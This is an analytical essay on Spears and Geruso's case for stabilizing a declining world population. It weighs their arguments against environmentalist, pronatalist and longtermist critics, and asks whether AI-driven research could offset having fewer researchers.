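- No future is more likely than one in which people worldwide choose to have too few children to replace their own generation.
- A stable world population would be better overall than one that keeps shrinking.
- Nobody yet knows how to stabilize a shrinking population, but humanity could learn how.

The case for the second claim is partly practical, since people benefit from one another's discoveries and share the cost of things like hospitals. The rest comes from population ethics. A good life is good for the person who lives it, so a future with more good lives has more value, even if those lives benefit no one else. Spears and Geruso compare a world of 5 billion flourishing people with a world of 500 million who are equally well off. Average utilitarianism ranks the two equally, but Spears and Geruso think the larger one could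 be better. They accept that some readers will finish the book unconvinced.

Their argument requires rejecting the neutral half of the procreation asymmetry, as Spears did in his earlier work, but it does not imply that anyone has a duty to have children. In the book, he and Geruso write that people who choose to have few or no children are probably not making a mistake.

In *Population collapse?*, an article for the campaign group Population Connection, Nater (2025) objects that the missing lives might not be wonderful, since hundreds of millions of people are still born into poverty. Spears and Geruso's argument covers only good lives, so this is an objection to their optimism about the future more than to their ethics. They are optimistic partly because the share of babies who die in their first year in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh has fallen from over 8% to under 5% in two decades.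 The state's population was growing at the time, so growth did not prevent the improvement, but this doesn't show that growth caused it.

Spears and Geruso defend stabilization without naming an ideal size, because they think no science can currently justify one. In an interview for *Should You Be Having More Babies?* (Rosin 2025), Spears said the decline might stop at 4 billion, 3 billion or 2 billion. Holding the population steady at any of these sizes would take an average of about two children per couple, so even someone who wants a much smaller population has to hope that birth rates eventually rise.

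Karpf objects that the book's arguments for stabilizing the population all support a massive increase equally well. He is largely right about the argument from good lives. By itself, it favours adding people for as long as the extra lives are good and the burden on everyone else is not too great. Spears and Geruso stop at stabilization because they are unsure how great that burden would be, and their ethics alone would not lead them to stop there.

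### The dispute with environmentalists

Many environmentalists expect a smaller population to limit climate change. Budolfson and colleagues tested this with a modified version of DICE, the climate-economy model that Spears had used in 2017. They compared two futures. In the first, the population follows the UN's medium projection to 2100 and then keeps shrinking as fertility converges to 1.66. In the second, fertility immediately rises to 2.04 in every country where it would otherwise be lower, and the population eventually levels off at about 13.5 billion. They chose this unrealistic jump to get an upper bound on the harm that more people could do.

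The stable population is 17% larger than the shrinking one in 2100 and 90% larger in 2200, a difference of just over 6 billion people. Under current climate policies, warming by 2200 reaches 4.25°C with the stable population and 4.17°C with the shrinking one.

A simpler calculation in the same paper shows why the gap is so small. If emissions per person fall at a constant yearly rate *d* and the population grows at a constant rate *g*, the total ever emitted is:

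past emissions + current yearly emissions ÷ (*d* − *g*)

Suppose *d* is 1.8% and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year. Future emissions then total 50 years' worth at today's level, about as much as humanity has emitted so far. If the population instead stays constant, they total about 56 years' worth, which raises the all-time total by only 5 or 6%. The effect is small because the difference in growth rates takes 50 years to change the number of people by 10%, and by then each person emits much less.

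The result therefore depends on decarbonization. In a worst case, where emissions fall very slowly, warming by 2200 is 6.36°C with the stable population and 5.89°C with the shrinking one. In an earlier paper that assumed no climate policy, Budolfson and Spears had found a gap of 0.7°C between high and low fertility. The new team also ran 192 variants with different assumptions about climate, damage and innovation. The stable population ended up with higher income per person in all of them, though it was poorer for some decades first because children are expensive. If people eventually remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, a larger population could pay for more removal. In one scenario where removal starts to exceed emissions in 2150, the world with more people is cooler from about 2210.

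These findings are compatible with the savings that the 2017 study found from a smaller population. That study fixed a limit on warming and measured the cost of staying under it, whereas the new study fixes climate policy and measures the warming. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data accepts the argument about timing in her article *Population growth or decline will have little impact on climate change* (Sustainability by Numbers). Kuruc, one of the co-authors, has since argued that a smaller population would bring negligible direct benefits to the environment more generally (Kuruc 2026).

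Spears often uses the example of China's air when he speaks to general audiences. In 2013 the American embassy in Beijing recorded a smog reading of 755 on a scale that ends at 500. Over the next decade China gained 50 million people, and its particulate pollution fell by half because the government closed coal plants and enforced new rules. In an interview published by WUSF (2025), the journalist Sarah McCammon pointed out that China's carbon emissions are still rising, and Spears answered that China is "a story in progress". The example shows that policy can outweigh population growth, but not that the extra people made no difference. Spears also says that climate change will be harder to solve than smog.

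Nater argues that climate change, species loss and resource depletion lack the cheap technical fixes that smog, acid rain and the ozone hole had. She would welcome a slow decline that comes from people freely choosing smaller families. In Spears's own projection with fertility at 1.66, the population falls to about 2 billion by 2400, which is roughly its size in 1930 and a level some researchers consider sustainable.

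The timing argument is a strong reply to Nater on climate, and the worst-case run also answers Karpf's complaint that the book assumes climate policy will succeed. Nater has a better case on other environmental problems. Budolfson and colleagues did not study biodiversity, animals or other kinds of pollution, and a population that is billions smaller in 2200 could need much less land. But the projection includes nothing that would stop the decline at 2 billion. Nater also wants the population to stabilize eventually, and she expects that better social support would let people have the two children that most say they want. Spears is less hopeful, partly because no government has yet brought fertility back to replacement.

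The timing argument also counts against treating low fertility as urgent. *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025), a post introducing the working paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that the same reasoning implies declining fertility will not be a major problem for a long while. Spears and Geruso partly agree, writing that "we have a few decades". But they want research to start now, and compare the situation to climate science in the 1950s.

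### The dispute with pronatalists

Spears disagrees with conservative pronatalists about both the causes of low fertility and the remedy. He and Geruso write that "nobody should be forced or required to have a baby". In *With a Whimper* they argue that coercive policies have ruined lives without clearly changing fertility from the course it would have taken anyway.

Some conservatives blame low birth rates on feminism or the decline of religion and marriage. In the interview with Rosin, Spears offered counterexamples. About 90% of Latin Americans are Christian, but the region's birth rate is 1.8. Nearly everyone in India marries, and the rate there is below two. South Korea has the largest gender pay gap in the OECD and the lowest birth rate of all. Spears thinks fertility might be higher if men did more to raise children. Rosin pointed out that birth rates are also low in the Scandinavian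 countries, which are relatively equal and offer generous parental leave. Spears replied that change may take generations of children seeing their parents manage work and family more easily. He may be right, but the Scandinavian record is evidence against his remedy, as South Korea's is against the conservative one.

Restricting abortion might even discourage some births. Geruso writes in the book that after a miscarriage he and his wife stopped trying for another child, because Texas's abortion laws made them doubt that she would get proper care if something went wrong. One family's decision can't show how common this is, but a simple case for restrictions doesn't account for this effect.

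Spears is also sceptical about paying people to have children. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) conclude that pronatal policies can have large effects on annual birth rates without much changing how many children women have over their lives. A bonus can do this by persuading couples to have a child sooner, which raises births now and lowers them later. Budolfson and colleagues cite estimates that a payment at birth worth 10% of a household's yearly income raises fertility by at most about 4%. Karpf objects that small effects might be enough over a long period, and that cheaper housing, parental leave and universal pre-school would improve people's lives anyway. A few such policies together could slow the decline considerably, since a fertility rate of 1.9 leads to a far larger population in 2200 than a rate of 1.66. To end the decline, though,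 they would have to raise fertility to replacement level and keep it there.

Several reviewers on the left nonetheless call the book pronatalist. Karpf describes it as the liberal case for pronatalism and notes that the authors never use the word or mention Musk in the main text, though they thank his foundation in the acknowledgements. He argues that with pronatalists in power in Washington, the book will help a movement whose aims its authors would hate. Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* introduces them as "Musk–funded economists". Its reviewer finds their population forecast plausible but is not persuaded that such a decline would be a disaster.

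Spears and Geruso want society to make larger families easier, so it is fair to call them pronatalists if the word means that policy or culture should encourage people to have more children. The label is misleading if it suggests that they share Musk's politics. They answer the separate worry about how others will use the book by saying that if careful people avoid the subject, only nationalists and opponents of women's rights will discuss it.

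Jennifer Sciubba, who heads the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation, develops this worry in *The Depopulation Panic* (2026), her review for *Foreign Affairs*. She praises the authors for defending individual rights but argues that they have not reconciled those rights with their goal. They write that deciding what to do about depopulation is a different question from choosing one's own family size. Sciubba replies that world population is the sum of such choices. People may agree that a stable population is good for humanity and still not want another child, and there is no world government to align their choices with that goal. She warns that officials could use the authors' argument to justify limits on contraception, just as fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilization in India and Peru.

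Spears and Geruso's position is more consistent than Sciubba suggests. In *With a Whimper* they treat low fertility as an externality, meaning that people have little reason to consider how their choices affect others. An outcome can then be bad even though nobody has chosen wrongly, and a government can respond by making some choices easier without forcing anyone. To show how much conditions matter, they point out that France and South Korea both leave pregnancy to free choice, yet the French birth rate is more than twice the Korean one.

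But France is below replacement as well, and the authors admit they know of no voluntary policy that would bring a country back to an average of two children per woman and keep it there. Sciubba would like them to propose research on housing costs, childcare regulation and why parents don't take the leave they are offered. Until a voluntary policy works, their two commitments conflict in practice, and a government that accepts both has to put free choice first and let the population shrink.

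## Longtermism, artificial intelligence and the value of human numbers, 2023 to 2026

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. In *With a Whimper*, a 2023 working paper that became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Geruso and Spears argue that longtermists have neglected falling birth rates. Longtermists mostly worry about sudden disasters such as a pandemic, an asteroid or a war with AI. Geruso and Spears describe a slower danger, in which the population shrinks for centuries until it is too small to survive a disaster that a larger population could have withstood. Karpf complains that a chapter of *After the Spike* is also an argument for longtermism, though it never uses the word.

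### Five million figures or three

Geruso and Spears start from a diagram in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which each stick figure stands for 10 billion people. MacAskill imagines 10 billion people living on Earth at a time for 500 million years, until changes in the Sun make the planet uninhabitable. If each person lives for a century, showing them all would take five million figures and fill 20,000 pages. MacAskill prints 954 of the figures. But if fertility everywhere settles at the American rate of 1.66, fewer than 30 billion people are still to be born, and three stick figures would be enough to represent them.

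MacAskill's number describes what could happen if humanity overcame every obstacle, while the three figures describe what would happen if people kept having families of a size now normal. Longtermists usually care about expected values, which the projection changes less than one might think. Geruso and Spears accept a 10% chance that fertility recovers by 2300. If one recovery in a hundred led to MacAskill's future, the expected number of future people would still be about 5,000 figures.

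The projection also affects the value of other longtermist work. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists overstate the value of preventing extinction, partly because they neglect population dynamics. If only 30 billion people were still to come, preventing extinction would save less than a millionth of the lives in MacAskill's total. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025), another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, argues that it is not, at least in standard population models. This makes sense if fertility is fixed, because 1% more people today means 1% more in every later generation, so preventing extinction is not the only way to have a lasting effect.

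Geruso and Spears set population ethics aside in the chapter and focus on what a small population could not do. In their main example, an asteroid will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. The cost is the same whether 10 billion or 10 million people are alive. At the same income per person, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million.

The arithmetic is right, but with fertility at 1.66, the population would not fall to 10 million until some time after 3100. It would still be about 2 billion in 2400, and the rest of the decline would take roughly another 25 generations. A world of 2 billion could raise the same amount as the larger world with a tax of 0.5%.

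The example also ignores threats that become more or less likely as the population grows, as Geruso and Spears say in a footnote. Many longtermists think the biggest dangers are of this kind, because people invent dangerous technologies as well as useful ones. More biologists might produce a vaccine sooner, but they might also produce an engineered virus sooner. A larger population is probably safer from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but this doesn't establish that it is safer overall.

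Some longtermists doubt that low fertility will last long enough to matter. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they wanted children. Now people who want children leave more descendants, so any genes behind that desire should spread. This could eventually raise birth rates, but fertility is still below replacement level in every rich country except Israel.

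Geruso and Spears also worry that population decline could work like a ratchet. People may never believe that the best population is larger than the one they are used to. If so, the most that any generation will manage is to stabilize the population, and starting earlier would preserve a larger one.

### Why more people might mean more progress

Geruso and Spears write that most theories of economic growth predict higher living standards in a larger population. One of the three reasons they give is that people in a large economy can specialize, spending their careers on narrow tasks and becoming very good at them. A world with a much smaller population could probably still make toasters, but it would have far fewer molecular biologists, and nobody can know whether it would have developed mRNA vaccines in time for Covid.

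Fixed costs matter for everyday things too. A restaurant has to pay rent however few people eat there, and it closes if too few do. Specialist hospitals, bus routes and sewers also need enough users to cover their fixed costs. So you are more likely to be able to get what you want when other people want it too.

The third reason is that ideas are non-rival: one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. In *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, a 2025 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Spears gave the example of antibiotics. A child who takes a pill uses it up, but the recipe remains available to everyone. His other example was kangaroo mother care, a way of keeping premature babies warm against their mothers' skin. Doctors and nurses in Colombia developed it because they lacked incubators, and nurses in Uttar Pradesh now use it to save lives.

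If ideas come from people, a shrinking population will have fewer new ones. Jones (2022) worked out how far this could slow economic growth. In the simplest case, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Let *g* be today's growth rate of knowledge and η the rate at which the population shrinks. After *t* years, knowledge is growing at the rate

*g* × e^(−η*t*)

Adding up this growth over all future years gives *g*/η, so the stock of knowledge approaches a limit of e^(*g*/η) times its present level. If *g* and η are both 1% a year, the limit is about 2.7 times today's stock. If the population is stable, knowledge keeps growing at the rate *g* without limit.

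The limit in this model depends heavily on how fast the population shrinks, although Geruso and Spears say that the exact fertility rate below two makes little difference to their conclusions. If the population shrinks by 0.7% a year, roughly the pace implied by a fertility rate of 1.66, knowledge grows about fourfold. If it shrinks by 0.2% a year, the pace for a rate of 1.9, knowledge grows almost 150-fold.

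The formula may also be too optimistic. If every doubling of knowledge halved the growth that a given number of people could produce, the 2.7 would fall to 2. Geruso and Spears add that Jones leaves out the work of keeping old knowledge usable, which a small population might not be able to do.

### What has happened where births fell

Over the past 70 years, countries with low birth rates have done better than these theories might suggest. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared birth rates in 1950 with economic growth between 1970 and 2020. One fewer birth per 100 people was associated with 26.8% higher GDP per working-age adult, and total GDP was no lower. Wages followed a similar but weaker pattern across local labour markets in the United States.

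They attribute the effect to employers adopting labour-saving technology when young workers are scarce. Places with lower birth rates had more labour-saving patents and more high-tech activity. Better schooling, more women in paid work and the move out of farming explained little of the effect.

Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of a population's size from those of its age. Civilian deaths mainly made the population smaller, while military deaths also made the workforce older. Total war deaths were associated with lower GDP per worker later, but military deaths were associated with higher. The gains therefore seem to come from a shortage of young workers rather than from having fewer people, which is compatible with Spears's view that having more people helps.

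Comparing countries also cannot test Jones's model directly. The world's population more than doubled between 1970 and 2020, so a country with few births could use inventions from a growing world, which no country could do if the whole world were shrinking. The study is still good evidence against the fear that a shortage of young workers must soon make people poorer.

In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are more pessimistic about growth. They think global fertility is probably already below replacement level, which is slightly above two children per woman. In July 2025, Spears was still citing a UN projection that the average would not fall to two until 2064.

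Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to fertility data from 236 countries since 1950, separating a shared trend from each country's own. The shared component peaked in 1978. Fertility is now falling because of the countries' own trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off. Most of the fall has come in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They conjecture that modern life makes it hard to raise a third child and easy to have none. They expect slow growth and, citing Geruso and Spears, only a small rebound in births, but they add that AI could change all of this.

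### Whether AI can replace the missing researchers

In the 2023 draft, Geruso and Spears allowed that technology might one day make population size less important. But they worried that the number of scientists and engineers might fall before that technology arrived, so "depopulation could win the race".

By 2025 Spears was more specific about AI, telling Hear This Idea that it might complement human researchers rather than replace them, as the waterwheel, the pencil and the spreadsheet complemented earlier workers. He said he did not know whether this would happen. In an interview with Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter about economic growth, he argued that if AI makes people more productive, "it's all the bigger loss to have fewer people".

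Once Jones's formula includes machines, its results depend heavily on which kind of technology AI turns out to be. The table illustrates this but is not part of his model. It assumes, as before, that *g* and η are both 1% a year.

| What machines do | Eventual knowledge, compared with today |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 times |
| Speed up research, but every discovery still needs the same amount of human work | 2.7 times |
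| Permanently triple what each person discovers | 20 times |
| Raise what each person discovers by 0.5% a year | 7.4 times |
| Raise what each person discovers by 1% a year or more | No limit |
| Do a fixed amount of research without people | No limit |

Even a modest, constant amount of research done by machines alone would remove the limit that a shrinking population puts on knowledge. If machines only complement people, the limit usually remains, though it may be much higher. Spears is right that each missing researcher is then a bigger loss, since a person whose output AI has tripled does the work of three researchers today. But knowledge can still keep growing if the machines improve as fast as the population shrinks.

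The evidence from 2026 is strongest in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, looked at the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. AI results had helped to settle 32 of them in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

AI does less well at research on AI itself. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved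 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

So "complement" is still a fair description of AI in much of science. But Spears's argument is about the next few centuries, and the UN doesn't expect the world's population to peak until the 2080s. When a success rate doubles in seven months, it is hard to believe that most research will still need people in 2200. Mathematics isn't typical of research, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it, whereas a clinical trial needs patients. Even so, the 2026 results seriously weaken the claim that depopulation could win the race, at least in the race to make discoveries.

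They also weaken the asteroid example, which assumes that the small society is no richer per person than the large one. If machines did most of the work, 10 million people might be able to build many rockets.

### Customers, children and enjoyment

Spears has three other replies to the suggestion that AI makes human numbers unimportant. The first, which he gave on Hear This Idea, is that even if AI lowers the cost of making things, it may not want the things that people want. Someone who likes sandwiches benefits from living among other people who like them because those customers help keep the sandwich shop open, which an AI system that never eats would not do.

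A smaller population spreads a product's fixed costs over fewer customers, but lowering those costs reduces the number of customers the product needs. Suppose a disease affects one person in 5 million and a treatment costs $400 million to develop. A world of 8 billion people has 1,600 patients, so development costs $250,000 per patient. A world of 2 billion has 400 patients, so it costs $1 million per patient. If AI cut the development cost to $100 million, the cost per patient in the smaller world would fall back to $250,000. AI could therefore make up for much of the lost demand where the fixed cost is mostly research or design. It would help less with a bus route or a concert, where much of the cost is in running the bus or staging the concert, however many people come.

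Spears also doubts that technology will bring birth rates back up. On Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), he discussed artificial wombs, which would let people have children without pregnancy. He thinks they could spare people a great deal of suffering but would not raise fertility to two. He imagines a button that produces a baby when pressed. Whoever presses it would still have to raise the child, and he suspects too few people would press it often enough.

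Spears points out that birth rates kept falling while washing machines and infant formula made parenting easier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because birth rates might have fallen further without them. But the thought experiment suggests that help with raising children would matter more than artificial wombs. In the Hear This Idea interview, he accepted that birth rates would probably rise if AI and robots removed all the hassle of having a child. He didn't expect this soon, and he added that technology might offer new pleasures that compete with parenthood. Progress in mathematics is little evidence about either possibility.

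Spears's last reply is that good experiences need somebody to have them. In 2023 he and Geruso wrote that human depopulation might not matter much if artificial intelligences could experience wellbeing and take humanity's place, and asked whether readers were sure this would happen. In 2025 he said he would be happy to count AI systems that can enjoy life "in a morally relevant way", but that otherwise a smaller population means less enjoyment. He called the goodness of people's lives his most important argument, ahead of the economic ones.

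The 2026 evidence does not weaken this argument, since a system could prove a famous theorem without enjoying anything. Progress in AI might even strengthen it. Spears observes that anyone choosing when a child should live would pick today over 400 years ago. If machines make future lives better still, each life that never happens is a greater loss.

Many longtermists expect conscious machines to far outnumber people eventually. Human lives would then contain only a small share of the world's wellbeing. On a total utilitarian view, though, additional happy people would still make the world better, unless they used resources that could support even more wellbeing in machines.
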